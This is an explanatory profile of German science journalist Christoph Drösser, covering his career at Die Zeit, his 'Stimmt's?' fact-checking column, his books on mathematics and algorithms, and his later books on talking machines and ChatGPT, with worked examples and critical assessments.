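# Christoph Drösser: science journalist, "Stimmt's?" columnist and author on mathematics and AI

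## Who is Christoph Drösser, and how did he get from mathematics to journalism?

Christoph Drösser (born 1958) is a German science journalist and author. He studied mathematics in Bonn, worked for many years as a science editor at the national weekly newspaper Die Zeit in Hamburg, and has lived in San Francisco as a freelancer since 2014. Since 1997 he has written the Die Zeit column "Stimmt's?" ("Is it true?"), in which he checks everyday claims that readers send him. He has also published more than 20 books, including popular introductions to mathematics and algorithms and, later, books on talking machines and on ChatGPT.

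### Bonn and the freelance years

Drösser is a mathematician by training. KITP's *Christoph Drösser*, the page that introduced him as a visitor to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, California, in 2014, says he has a graduate degree in the subject. This need not mean doctoral work, because German universities in his student years usually awarded a Diplom or a Magister, roughly equivalent to a master's, as the first full degree. His profiles list no doctorate, university post or mathematical research. The Org's *Christoph Drösser*, an entry in an online business directory, lists philosophy as his second subject at Bonn. That may well be right, but the other profiles mention only mathematics.

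He worked for about ten years as a freelance author for newspapers, magazines, radio and television, according to Worldcrunch's *Cristoph Drösser*, his author page on an English-language news site that translates foreign journalism. This was after university and before he joined a newsroom. BookBrainz's *Christoph Drösser*, a volunteer-maintained catalogue entry, lists a September 1996 paperback on a mathematical subject, fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between true and false. For example, "the room is warm" might be true to degree 0.6 at 19 degrees Celsius, and a heating controller can then respond gradually instead of switching on and off. The book's subtitle, *Methodische Einführung in krauses Denken*, translates roughly as "a methodical introduction to muddled thinking" ("kraus" literally means frizzy).

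Midway through his decade as a freelancer, Drösser spent the academic year 1993–94 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a Knight Science Journalism Fellow. The programme, which began in 1983, gives working journalists time away from their jobs to study. *Knight Fellows selected for '94-'95*, the MIT News announcement of the following class, describes nine months of independent study in fields of the fellow's choice, plus seminars and field trips with several dozen leading researchers. That class was the programme's twelfth, which would put Drösser in the eleventh.

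### Die Zeit

Sources conflict on when he joined Die Zeit. Weltreporter's *Christoph Drösser*, his page at a network of German-language foreign correspondents, lists him at the newspaper from 1988 to 2015. Worldcrunch, the Canadian Hakai Magazine and his literary agency page, UKLitag's *Christoph Drösser*, all report that he spent 18 years there before moving to California. Given a move in 2014, that implies he started around 1996.

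The later start looks more likely. Drösser's ten freelance years after Bonn, which Worldcrunch says included the MIT year, fit easily before 1996, but a staff job from 1988 leaves little room for them. Three profiles give the same figure, but this is weaker support than it seems, because author notes like these often go back to one text that the author supplied. Perhaps Drösser began writing for Die Zeit as a freelancer in 1988 and Weltreporter counts from then, which would explain the earlier date, but this is a guess.

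He edited and reported on science and technology. "Stimmt's?" started in 1997, soon after the likelier of his two possible starting dates, and later spread to radio. According to the publisher's author note for *Stimmt's?* (2003), a collected edition of the column, versions aired every working day on Radio Eins and NDR 2. The Org dates his daily radio column for the Berlin-Brandenburg broadcaster to April 2002.

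Drösser kept writing about mathematics as a reporter. In September 2007 Die Zeit published his portrait of Günter Ziegler, then president of the German Mathematical Association (DMV), under the headline *Ein etwas anderer Streber* (2007), or "a slightly different kind of swot". Germany had declared 2008 its Year of Mathematics, and Ziegler wanted to use it to win the public over to a school subject that many Germans dread. Drösser begins with a T-shirt of Ziegler's printed with the sentence "I was always bad at maths", which was also the title of Ziegler's column in the association's bulletin. Drösser then writes that Ziegler was of course never bad at maths, having excelled at school and risen quickly at university. This opening introduces Ziegler before any mathematics, and readers who have said the same sentence in earnest see a mathematician use it as a joke.

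### ZEIT Wissen and the prizes

In 2004 Die Zeit's publisher launched ZEIT Wissen, a popular science magazine, and made Drösser its first editor-in-chief. The first issue came out on 4 December. The Munich daily Süddeutsche Zeitung started a science magazine at about the same time. ZEIT Wissen covers technology and research alongside health, food, photography and art, a mixture that has drawn comparisons with the American magazine Wired. It still appears every two months and had a circulation of about 104,000 at the end of 2024. Drösser ran the magazine until 2006. When he stayed in Santa Barbara in 2014, KITP described him as an editor and staff reporter in Die Zeit's science section.

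Drösser won the first of his prizes in this period. Medium Magazin, a German trade magazine for journalists, names journalists of the year in several fields. According to Weltreporter, it ranked him first among science journalists in 2005 and third in 2010. The title honours a journalist's work rather than a single article. 2005 was also his first full year as head of the new magazine, but we can't tell from the date alone whether that influenced the jury.

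Drösser received the DMV's media prize in 2008 for his contributions to the popularisation of mathematics, according to KITP. The German science news service idw, reporting on the 2025 award, said that a jury chooses the winner for outstanding achievement in communicating and popularising mathematics, and that the prize is worth €5,000. The timing of Drösser's award makes sense, since 2008 was the Year of Mathematics and his book *Der Mathematikverführer* ("The Math Seducer") was a national bestseller. He had also profiled the DMV's president in Die Zeit the year before.

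### Seven weeks in Santa Barbara

In 2014 Drösser spent seven weeks as journalist in residence at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), which brings researchers together for programmes lasting several weeks. A journalist in residence may sit in on them. Before he arrived, he was most looking forward to the seminars where physicists meet biologists and brain scientists, and he hoped "not to drown in equations". The comments he wrote for KITP afterwards are the most candid account of his own work among these profiles.

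One of the programmes was a six-week seminar on how the brain represents space and time, where the Norwegian neuroscientist Edvard Moser presented the discovery of grid cells in the brains of rats. A grid cell is a nerve cell that fires whenever the animal crosses one of many points on the floor that form a regular pattern of triangles. The spacing and position of the pattern vary from cell to cell, so the cells' combined activity can show where the rat is, much as the hour and minute hands together show the time. The rat's brain supplies these patterns as a kind of coordinate system for its surroundings.

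That October, Edvard Moser shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with May-Britt Moser and John O'Keefe. Drösser had spent a week with him and attended several of the seminar's lectures. He writes that he found the work very interesting but did not see how much it mattered for understanding the brain, or for the relation between objective and subjective reality. The Mosers had also won that year's €750,000 Körber Prize, which is presented annually in Hamburg, the city Drösser calls his home town.

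He concludes from this that science journalists can get lost among specialists discussing current work with one another. Despite his degree, he gave up on following most talks in detail after two or three lectures. He thinks he should have approached the scientists more often, in the coffee breaks or at the blackboards in the hallways, and asked them very basic questions. He might then have had "a private lecture from a future Nobel laureate". But nobody at the seminar knew who would win the prize, so his failure to predict it does not necessarily mean he listened badly.

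In the same comments, Drösser writes that such weeks can change a life, and that in his case they "sped up a big decision" he had been considering for quite some time. He also cites a teacher from an earlier fellowship on the other side of the country, presumably the one at MIT, who advised that everyone should change something in their life every seven years, at work, at home or both. He does not say what the decision was, but since he moved to San Francisco the same year, it was probably the move.

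### Working from San Francisco

According to Weltreporter's page, Drösser moved to San Francisco because he could watch the digital transformation of the world up close there, "for better or worse". The page also describes the city as one of the most tolerant places to live. The move made sense for a science journalist with a mathematics degree, because many of the companies whose products he would go on to explain to German readers have offices in the city or within an hour's drive of it.

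Drösser's main audience remained German after he moved to the United States. Weltreporter lists his chief clients as Die Zeit and its website, Radio Eins, and the public broadcasters Deutschlandfunk and SWR. In the United States he has worked for Columbia Journalism Review, which covers the press and also dates his move to 2014, and for Undark, a non-profit digital magazine about science and society. Deborah Blum and Tom Zeller Jr. founded Undark in 2016 under the Knight Science Journalism Program, which had brought Drösser to MIT more than twenty years earlier. He has also written for Hakai Magazine, which covers coastal science and life, and in October 2024 Worldcrunch ran an English-language article by him and Gabriele Magro on research into déjà vu.

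Two further fellowships brought him back towards mathematics. In 2017 he was journalist in residence at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. Researchers in that field use proofs to establish which problems a computer can solve and how many steps a solution must take, so much of their work is effectively mathematics. He also held a fellowship at MIP.labor, a workshop at Freie Universität Berlin where science journalists develop new ways to present mathematics, computer science and physics. Günter Ziegler, the subject of the 2007 portrait, initiated the workshop. He and the project leader, Anna Maria Hartkopf, explained in *MIP.labor* why they run it separately from institutional communication. Without that separation, it would be hard to tell a journalist there from a university press officer.

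Since 2020 he has also written children's books, one of which, *100 Kinder* ("100 Children"), was nominated for the 2021 Youth Literature Prize. *Christoph Droesser*, his entry in The Open Notebook's directory of freelance science writers, lists AI, mathematics and musicology as his keywords. He has kept up his weekly column for Die Zeit through all these changes of employer and continent.

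## How does "Stimmt's?" test an everyday claim?

In each "Stimmt's?" column, Drösser answers a single question in a few paragraphs. Die Zeit prints the question as the headline, with the reader's name and town. The first question came from the internet in 1997. Later ones also came from an online forum that Die Zeit ran for the column's followers.

### Which questions he looks for

Drösser describes a typical question as a piece of everyday wisdom that almost everyone has heard, but that can make even professors in the field stop and think. He says he soon noticed in his research that science deals surprisingly rarely with the simplest questions.

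When researchers have studied a popular belief, Drösser can look up the answer and summarize it. Often they have not, probably because a scientist gains little by testing a saying that has no bearing on any theory. He then has to ask specialists, work the answer out from what is already known, or go and look for himself.

### Book spines, April 2011

*Gibt es eine Regel für die Beschriftung von Buchrücken?* ("Is there a rule for the lettering on book spines?"), a column from 7 April 2011, includes all the steps in about 220 words. In it, Drösser answers a reader in Berlin. The question is not really about a piece of everyday wisdom, so he evidently does not hold strictly to his own definition.

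Drösser starts with a count of the books in his office, which he calls brief and unrepresentative. On 88 percent of the German-language books, the title runs up the spine, so readers have to tilt their heads to the left. The exceptions are almost all scholarly works. On the English-language books, the title always runs down the spine, so readers have to tilt their heads to the right.

An international standard from 1985, ISO 6357, specifies the downward version, and the German book trade association recommends it too. But very few German publishers comply, and Drösser concludes that there is no binding rule.

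A standard does exist, but most German publishers ignore it, so a plain "no" would have been misleading and a plain "yes" worse. Drösser therefore distinguishes two meanings of "rule", a recommendation and an obligation, and gives an answer for each.

He also asks which version is better for readers but doesn't settle the question. A downward title is the right way up when the book lies flat with its cover facing up. The usual argument for the German version is that a reader walking along a shelf from left to right, with the head tilted to the left, sees the titles follow one another from top to bottom, like lines on a page, whereas with the head tilted to the right they run from bottom to top. Drösser writes that the mixture of the two leads to wild head-turning, and he doubts that this is healthy.

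The 88 percent comes without a total, so it could be 22 books out of 25 or 440 out of 500. If the shelf were a random sample of German books, the smaller count would be compatible with a true share of about 70 to 96 percent, and the larger with about 85 to 91 percent. But the shelf is not a random sample. A science editor probably owns more scholarly books than most people do, and these tend to follow the standard, so the share among German books in general may well be higher than 88 percent.

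None of this undermines the verdict, because many publishers do ignore the standard, which is enough to show that they are free to. Readers can check this on their own shelves, and Drösser gives the standard's number and title so that anyone can look it up. He says people repeatedly cite the walking-reader argument, but he names no one who does. A percentage without a total or an argument without a source matters little for book spines, but it would be more serious in an answer about medicine, where readers could not make up for the gap with their own observations.

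### Making a saying precise enough to check

Many of the claims in his collections are harder to pin down. One of the best known is that people use only 10 percent of their brain's capacity. Checking it requires first deciding what "capacity" means. If it means brain tissue, the claim is false, because brain scans show activity throughout the organ and damage to almost any part of it has some effect. If it means the share of nerve cells firing strongly at a given moment, the figure is indeed small, because firing uses a lot of energy. But the other cells fire strongly at other moments, so they are not idle reserves, and if every cell fired at once, the result would be something like a seizure.

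Drösser also asks whether Asians are unable to tell R from L. The word "Asians" is too broad. Japanese has only one consonant in this range, and many adults who grew up speaking only Japanese find the English sounds hard to tell apart. Mandarin has an L and a sound resembling R, and its speakers distinguish them. The difficulty comes from the language a person learned as a child, so no single answer is correct for the whole continent.

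Another question is whether milk curdles faster during a thunderstorm. It could, even if lightning has nothing to do with it. Thunderstorms tend to come in warm, humid weather, and the bacteria that sour raw milk multiply faster in the warmth. People would have noticed this easily before refrigerators and pasteurisation. A one-word verdict of "true" or "false" would tell the reader little, because it would cover only the observation or only the supposed cause.

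A calculation can help test the claim that hot water freezes faster than cold. Evaporation could make this possible by leaving less water to freeze, even though the hot water must first cool to the cold water's starting temperature. Cooling a kilogram of water from 90 degrees Celsius to 0 requires removing about 380 kilojoules of heat, and evaporating a kilogram takes roughly 2,400 kilojoules. If evaporation did all the cooling, about 15 percent of the water would be gone by the time the rest reached 0 degrees. In a real freezer, much of the heat escapes through the walls of the container, so less water evaporates, and a lid prevents almost all evaporation.

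The calculation shows that the claim is not absurd, but it cannot show that the effect happens in an ordinary freezer. Experiments have not settled this either. Erasto Mpemba, who had noticed the effect while making ice cream as a schoolboy in Tanzania, published measurements with the physicist Denis Osborne in 1969. In 2016 Henry Burridge and Paul Linden timed how long hot and cold water took to reach 0 degrees and found no sign that the hot water got there first. They also found that a small difference in thermometer height could make the effect seem to occur. But their test stopped at 0 degrees, and water often cools several degrees further before ice forms, by an amount that varies between attempts. The effect probably does not occur reliably, and whether it appears depends on what you measure.

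### Radio, books and revisions

The weekly newspaper column uses about 50 questions a year, while the radio version uses about 250 because Drösser answers one every working morning on Radio Eins. The podcast's description invites listeners to send in their own questions and guarantees that he will answer them. He has remarked that scientists rarely study simple questions, so some of his answers are presumably that nobody knows.

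An undated listing shows 1,039 podcast episodes over seven years. A broadcast every working day would have made about 1,750 in that time, so either the column had long breaks or the podcast leaves out some broadcasts. If the radio column began in 2002, the podcast covers only part of its run.

The publisher Rowohlt collected the newspaper columns in paperback. By October 2003 there were three volumes, which it reissued together as a single 432-page book. In May 2011 it published a new edition of the first volume, with illustrations by the German cartoonists Rattelschneck. In its description of this edition, Rowohlt says that Drösser's answers have been thoroughly reviewed and updated, but not which ones changed.

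In the first volume, Drösser considers whether people catch a cold from getting wet and chilled. The textbook answer is that viruses, not low temperatures, cause colds. In 2005, however, Claire Johnson and Ronald Eccles of Cardiff University reported a trial with 180 volunteers, half of whom sat with their feet in cold water for 20 minutes. Over the following days, 13 of the 90 chilled volunteers said they had a cold, compared with 5 of the 90 others.

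This evidence is weak because the numbers are small, the volunteers reported their own symptoms, and they knew whether their feet had been cold. It also doesn't challenge the role of viruses, since chilling might only bring out an infection that a person already has. Still, it makes a flat "false" harder to defend than when the 2003 collection appeared, and a new edition could take the trial into account.

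It is unclear whether the column still runs in 2026. Weltreporter's undated profile of Drösser describes the column as current and mentions his 2017 fellowship, so it was probably still running at least two decades after it began.

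## How do his books explain mathematics and algorithms?

Drösser's popular books usually start with people who have a problem and introduce the mathematics when they need it. Most of the 17 chapters in his 2008 bestseller *Der Mathematikverführer* are built this way. In one, a works council complains about average pay. In another, a gambler who doubles his stake after every loss at roulette loses more than 10,000 euros when red comes up eleven times in a row. A first stake of 5 euros is enough for that, because eleven stakes, each double the last, add up to 10,235 euros.

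### Six molecules and a fighter jet

In the opening chapter, on estimating, Drösser first asks whether the air we breathe contains molecules from Goethe's last breath. A litre of air, about one breath, holds roughly 2.4 × 10²² molecules, and the whole atmosphere holds about 10⁴⁴. If the air has mixed thoroughly since Goethe died in 1832, about one molecule in 4 × 10²¹ was in that last breath, so each of our breaths contains about six. Drösser admits that the calculation is rather crazy and that he rounded generously at every step. He doesn't mind whether the answer is 6, 2 or 20, because he only wants the order of magnitude.

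He then applies the same method to public money, asking whether the price of one Eurofighter combat jet would pay for a year of basic benefit for 180, 1,800 or 18,000 people. The benefit was Hartz IV, Germany's support for the long-term unemployed, and its standard rate was 345 euros a month, or 4,140 euros a year. Germany had ordered 180 of the jets, which Drösser prices at 75 million euros each. Dividing the price of one jet by the yearly benefit gives about 18,000 people.

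Hartz IV also covered rent and heating, which the standard rate leaves out. If these cost another 300 euros a month, the jet would support about 9,700 people, roughly half of 18,000 but more than five times 1,800. The time span matters more, because a jet flies for decades. If its price is spread over 25 years, it supports only about 725 people at a time. Drösser's answer is correct because he asks about a single year, but a defence minister could use the same figures to make the jet sound cheap.

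Drösser expects readers to object that he is comparing unlike things, and even that the calculation is demagogic. He replies that every euro can be spent only once, so anyone who wants the jets must show both that the country needs them and that it can afford them. This is a reasonable demand, though the division can't measure how much defence is worth.

Drösser uses images to explain small probabilities. In one example, someone has driven a post two centimetres wide into the ground somewhere beside the motorway from Hamburg to Berlin. You drive the route at night and fire one shot at the roadside whenever you like. Your chance of hitting the post is about one in 14 million, the same as the chance of picking all six numbers in the German lottery, because the route is about 280 kilometres long, or 14 million times the width of the post.

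### The DNA match

The second chapter is a short crime story. Someone strangles a woman on the night shift at a petrol station, and the forensic examiner finds blood under her fingernails. The DNA matches that of Matthias Bernsdorf, who is in a database of sex offenders, has served five years for rape and has no alibi. The examiner is at least 99.99 percent sure that they have the right man. Inspector Behnke has doubts, partly because Bernsdorf has no record of robbery or theft. Drösser then leaves the story and starts to calculate.

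The calculation depends on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which is the share of cases with B in which A also holds. Swapping A and B can change the result. For example, the probability that an innocent man matches can be tiny while the probability that a matching man is innocent is large. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

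Drösser prepares readers with an easier case. A witness sees a taxi damage a parked car at night and says it was blue. Tests show that he tells blue from green correctly 80 percent of the time. But the town has 25 green taxis and only 5 blue ones. If all 30 drove past, he would correctly call 4 of the blue ones blue and mistakenly call 5 of the green ones blue. So when he says "blue", he is wrong in 5 cases out of 9.

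In the murder case, the examiner says that one man in a million shares the culprit's DNA profile by chance, and that the test wrongly reports a match for one in 100,000 men whose profile is different. He does not say how many men could have committed the crime. The petrol station is on a busy main road, so Drösser assumes 10 million, perhaps the number living within 200 kilometres.

| | Test reports a match | Test reports no match |
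|---|---|---|
| Same profile as the culprit | 11 | 0 |
| Different profile | 100 | 9,999,889 |

The 11 men in the top row are the culprit and ten others who happen to share his profile. The test would report 111 matches, made up of these 11 men and 100 errors, and only one of the 111 is guilty. Without other evidence, the probability that Bernsdorf did it is 1 in 111, or about 0.9 percent. Repeating the test should remove the errors, but the ten innocent men who share the profile will match every time. That leaves a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

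Drösser explains all this by counting men and taxis, and good evidence supports this choice. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of the same type, some in percentages and some in counts. People correctly solved 16 percent of the problems with percentages and 46 percent of those with counts.

He goes too far, though, when he calls the taxi witness's statement worthless. It raises the probability that the taxi was blue from 5 in 30, or 17 percent, to 4 in 9, or 44 percent. That isn't enough for a conviction, but it is evidence. The DNA match is much stronger, since it cuts 10 million suspects to 11. Suppose phone records showed that the culprit was one of 1,000 men near the petrol station that night, and that Bernsdorf was among them. The expected number of innocent men in that group with the same profile would be about 0.001, so a confirmed match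 would make his guilt about 99.9 percent likely. Behnke still needs ordinary police work, as Drösser concludes, but he might not need much.

The repeat test is also less reliable than the chapter suggests. Drösser multiplies the two error rates, which is right only if the errors are independent. A contaminated sample will give the same wrong result again. In 2009, German police found that an unknown woman's DNA, which had turned up at about 40 crime scenes, came from a worker who had handled the cotton swabs before the police used them. Modern DNA profiles are usually far rarer than one in a million, so chance matches matter less today and contamination matters more.

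### Hens, logicians and 100 children

Drösser sometimes sets out the algebra openly instead of working it into a plot. The third chapter begins with a mistake by Marilyn vos Savant, an American columnist whom the Guinness Book of Records listed for years as having the highest measured IQ. She was asked how many hens it takes to lay six eggs in six days if one and a half hens lay one and a half eggs in one and a half days. She answered one. Drösser first works out that one hen lays one egg in one and a half days, or two thirds of an egg per day. In six days a hen lays four eggs, so six eggs take one and a half hens. He derives a general formula over several pages and admits that the derivation is a bit long-winded.

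The "Verführer" series later covered other subjects, including physics and music. *Der Logikverführer* (Drösser, 2012) opens with a joke in which three logicians walk into a bar and the waitress asks whether they all want a beer. The first says he doesn't know, the second says the same, and the third says yes. If either of the first two had not wanted a beer, he would have known that the answer was no. So both want one, and the third, who wants one too, can answer for everybody. The joke contains the inference the reader is supposed to learn, so it is more useful to the explanation than the hens are in the earlier book.

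His prize-nominated children's book *100 Kinder* (2020) shrinks the world's roughly two billion children to 100 and describes how these 100 live. Each represents about 20 million real children. A child who hasn't learned percentages yet can still picture 9 children out of 100. The drawback is that anything affecting fewer than one child in 200 rounds down to zero, even if it affects several million.

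### A recipe with loops

*Total berechenbar?* (Drösser, 2016) is about algorithms. "Berechenbar" means both "computable" and "predictable", and Drösser uses the title to ask whether computers can calculate us. He writes that many people who talk about algorithms would struggle to define one. He defines an algorithm as a series of unambiguous instructions, like a recipe.

His example is an asparagus flan by Wolfram Siebeck, for decades a food writer at Die Zeit. Drösser turned part of the recipe into a flow chart that a cooking robot could follow if necessary. It includes these steps:

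1. Peel 500 grams of asparagus, boil it for 15 minutes and cut it up.
2. Set the tips aside and purée the rest.
3. Press the purée through a sieve. Is all the liquid out? If not, press again.
4. Set a counter to 1 and butter a mould. Has the counter reached 4? If not, add 1 and butter the next mould.
5. Bake the filled moulds in a hot water bath. Has the flan set? If not, keep baking.

Steps 3 to 5 contain loops, in which the cook checks a condition and goes back if it is not met, so a few lines can produce any number of actions. Drösser points out that a finite list of instructions does not guarantee a finite process. If the oven is off, for example, the flan never sets and step 5 goes on forever. Some computer scientists, including Donald Knuth, who wrote the standard work on the subject, reserve "algorithm" for procedures that always end.

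The flow chart also shows where a recipe is imprecise. Siebeck tells the cook to season with salt, pepper and nutmeg but gives no amounts, so the cook can still ruin the dish. Twenty years earlier, Drösser had discussed similarly vague statements in his book on fuzzy logic, such as "the soup is salty", which can be partly true.

Hagenhoff (2018), in lecture slides for students of book studies, quotes Drösser's distinction between an algorithm, such as a recipe, and a computer program. The algorithm is the general structure of a clearly defined process, and the program translates it into a language that the computer understands. The same algorithm can therefore exist in many programs, just as the same flan can appear in a German and a French cookbook.

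In the appendix, Drösser covers the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. Unlike a recipe, it leaves nothing to judgment. For 252 and 105, dividing the larger by the smaller leaves a remainder of 42. Dividing 105 by 42 leaves 21, and dividing 42 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Each remainder is smaller than the one before and none can fall below zero, so the procedure has to stop.

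### Less threatening, or just better explained?

According to its publisher, Hanser, Drösser's book takes away the threatening aura of algorithms. Drösser wants to demystify them a little. One of his examples is a supermarket chain's algorithm that can detect that a customer is pregnant. He explains that the program, though it sounds like spying, just checks what she has bought and raises an alarm when certain products appear.

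This makes the method less mysterious, but the customer may find it just as intrusive, since the shop still learns something she has not told it. His taxi calculation is arguably more reassuring. Suppose 2 percent of customers are pregnant and the program flags 90 percent of them, along with 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 customers, it would flag 180 who are pregnant and 490 who are not.

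In his introduction, Drösser describes searching Google's images for "CEO". The first 49 pictures showed men, the 50th showed a Barbie doll, and the first real woman came 67th. He sees no malice in this, because the program reflects what people post and click on, but it also reinforces the status quo. He adds that many algorithms are meant to sort people. A program that assesses creditworthiness has to prefer some applicants to others, and a human always chooses the criteria.

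He oversimplifies when he claims that the law forbids banks to use a customer's neighbourhood as one of these criteria. German data protection law at the time banned credit scores based only on address data but allowed an address to be one factor among several.

According to Hanser, the verdict on algorithms in Drösser's book is positive for predicting disasters and epidemics and negative for stock trading. Both judgments have exceptions. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search queries, at one point predicted more than twice as many flu-related doctor's visits as US health authorities recorded. The crash of 6 May 2010 supports the negative verdict on trading, since automated selling helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent during the day before they recovered most of the loss within minutes. But Terrence Hendershott and colleagues found in 2011 that algorithmic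 trading had made large American shares cheaper to trade. The damage seems to depend on how the programs interact under stress, which is hard to see by examining any one of them.

The publisher chose the review extracts that accompany Drösser's book, so they are predictably favourable. The most reserved is by Leonid Leiva in NZZ am Sonntag, who calls the book a successful popularisation that works as an introduction, but adds that dealing intelligently with algorithms will remain one of society's greatest tasks. That assessment seems fair, since Drösser often uses algorithms that are years or decades old because they are simple enough to explain. Readers learn the principle, but not necessarily the algorithms companies use today.

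He also calls blaming algorithms for the world's ills a German speciality. *Angriff der Algorithmen* (O'Neil, 2017), also published by Hanser, weakens this claim. Its German subtitle warns of manipulated elections and ruined careers, but the book first came out in New York in 2016 as *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

### What has changed since 2016

Drösser was sceptical about state supervision of algorithms. The novelist Juli Zeh had called in Die Zeit for a "TÜV" for algorithms, named after the German bodies that inspect cars, and some European politicians wanted Google to disclose its algorithms. Drösser thought forced disclosure was unfair to companies. He preferred to have outside experts test a secret program by feeding it different inputs and comparing the results.

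The European Union has since adopted more regulation than he wanted, though it does not make companies publish their code. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must also pay for independent audits every year. The AI Act of 2024 classes software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness as high-risk. In most such cases the provider may carry out the required assessment itself, whereas car owners must have their cars inspected by an independent body such as the TÜV.

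Outside testing has also been useful. In 2022 Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah of the University of Washington re-examined Google's image search. A search for "CEO" now showed more women, but adding "United States" lowered their share again.

The biggest change concerns neural networks, programs that adjust large sets of numbers during training until their outputs fit the examples. In 2016 Drösser told readers to watch them especially closely, because not even the programmer knows which rules such a network has learned. He was right, and his point soon applied to one of his own examples, the chess computer, which his introduction describes as calculating the possible moves up to a certain depth and evaluating them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. Stockfish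 added a neural network of its own in 2020. You can still draw a flow chart of the arithmetic in such a program, but you can't use it to find out why the program rates one move above another.

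## What does he say about talking machines and ChatGPT?

Drösser has written two books on talking machines for Duden, the publisher of Germany's best-known dictionary. *Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden* (Drösser, 2020), or "When Things Talk to Us", covers voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, chatbots (programs that converse in ordinary language), and programs that write texts. *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?* (Drösser, 2024), or "What Is AI Doing to Our Language?", is mostly about ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

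He opens both books by telling readers that the books are out of date or soon will be. For the 2020 book, he interviewed Miles Brundage of OpenAI about its language model GPT-2. A day later the company announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters, and he quickly made some changes to the chapter. In the 2024 book he expressly leaves out regulation, oversight of AI companies and copyright, although he had discussed state supervision of algorithms in *Total berechenbar?*.

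### Rules or examples

In 2020 Drösser still felt slightly odd giving orders to his phone. He compared it to a parade ground, where an officer gives a command and expects an action, not a reply. He thought machines would answer more and more often, but he didn't want to call them "beings" and settled on "entities". He pointed out that the voice assistants' witty or flirtatious remarks were stock phrases that designers had written.

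He explains the recent progress by comparing two ways people learn a language. At school we memorise vocabulary and grammar rules, and early programmers tried to teach computers the same way. To understand speech, a program had to split the stream of sound into individual sounds, build words from them and identify each word's grammatical function before it could determine the meaning. This took a lot of manual work and gave disappointing results. Neural networks learn from examples, more like children learning their mother tongue.

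In one experiment in the later book, Drösser typed in "Gestern ging ich in die Stadt und sah ein" ("Yesterday I went into town and saw a"), and ChatGPT continued the sentence with a piece of street art. On a second try it continued with a duo of street musicians, because the program chooses its words partly at random. Both German nouns are neuter, as "ein" requires here, since a masculine noun would need "einen" and a feminine one "eine". A language model can learn this pattern from enough sentences, whereas with the old method a programmer would have had to enter the rule and the gender of every noun.

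Drösser stresses that the way the network learns is only similar to the way a human does. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and word fragments, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13.

He also wrote in 2020 that neural networks were increasingly hitting limits, though he added that the technique would probably achieve more. The claim about limits already looked doubtful for language, because GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 and owed most of its new abilities to its size. In 2024 he is more careful and warns readers not to claim that language models will never have a particular linguistic ability. One of the chapter summaries goes against this warning with the claim that real innovation remains foreign to machines, but ChatGPT wrote the summaries and Drösser printed them unedited.

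Christian Erxleben reviewed *Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden* for the German technology site BASIC thinking in March 2021 and praised it for explaining complex systems clearly without becoming flippant. He also welcomed its criticism of manipulation by machines and of Amazon and Google's dominance of the voice assistant market. According to the review, Drösser ends with the idea that an AI could imitate people after their death using the photos, videos and messages they leave behind. Erxleben recommends the book to beginners, which seems right because it covers 70 years of research in 146 pages.

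### A parrot with an answer for everything

The 2024 book starts with philosophers. In 1637 Descartes argued that we could tell machines built to look like us from real people because the machines could never use words as we do. Diderot wrote that if he found a parrot with an answer for everything, he would call it a thinking being without hesitation. Drösser dates this to 1769, but the sentence comes from Diderot's *Pensées philosophiques* of 1746.

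Drösser writes that Diderot's parrot now exists and is called ChatGPT. Its answers may be right or wrong, original or dull, but they always sound human. Diderot said he would consider a parrot that could answer everything a thinking being, but Drösser calls such programs soulless algorithms. He thinks we still feel an uncanny closeness to them, because language is our best evidence of what goes on inside another person. Until recently, almost anyone who read a well-formed sentence could safely assume that a person had written it.

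His older example of this effect is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's statements into questions or invitations to go on. If you said you had been out in a boat, it might ask you to tell it about boats. People confided in the program and said they felt understood, even after being told how it worked. Drösser says Weizenbaum meant it as a joke about our gullibility. This oversimplifies a little, since Weizenbaum presented ELIZA in 1966 as a tool for studying conversation between people and machines, and the strength of the reactions disturbed him.

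In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. In Drösser's simplified version, a person chats for five minutes with a hidden partner and then decides whether it is a human or a program. If the program fools people at least 30 percent of the time, it counts as intelligent.

Turing made a forecast and did not set this pass mark. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the original sentence, in which Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In his game the questioner also talks to a human and has to say which is which. Guessing would be right half the time, so a program indistinguishable from a human would fool about 50 percent of questioners rather than 30 percent.

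The mistake is common, but it matters here because Drösser also says that no program before ChatGPT had the slightest chance of passing. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event in London that it was human. That program would count as intelligent under Drösser's rule, though hardly any researcher thinks it was.

He then tries the game with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. It answers that it had a croissant and coffee for breakfast, but almost every reply includes a reminder that it is a computer program. It multiplies 634 by 226 correctly, and when he remarks that this was rather fast for a human, it replies that it is having a good day for arithmetic. In a dialogue Turing invented for his 1950 paper, the player imitates a human much more convincingly by waiting about 30 seconds before adding two numbers and getting the sum wrong by 100.

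Drösser finds the conversation quite fluent without the disclaimers, and asks readers to judge for themselves. The conversation is a good demonstration but a weak test, because he knew he was talking to a machine and had no human partner for comparison.

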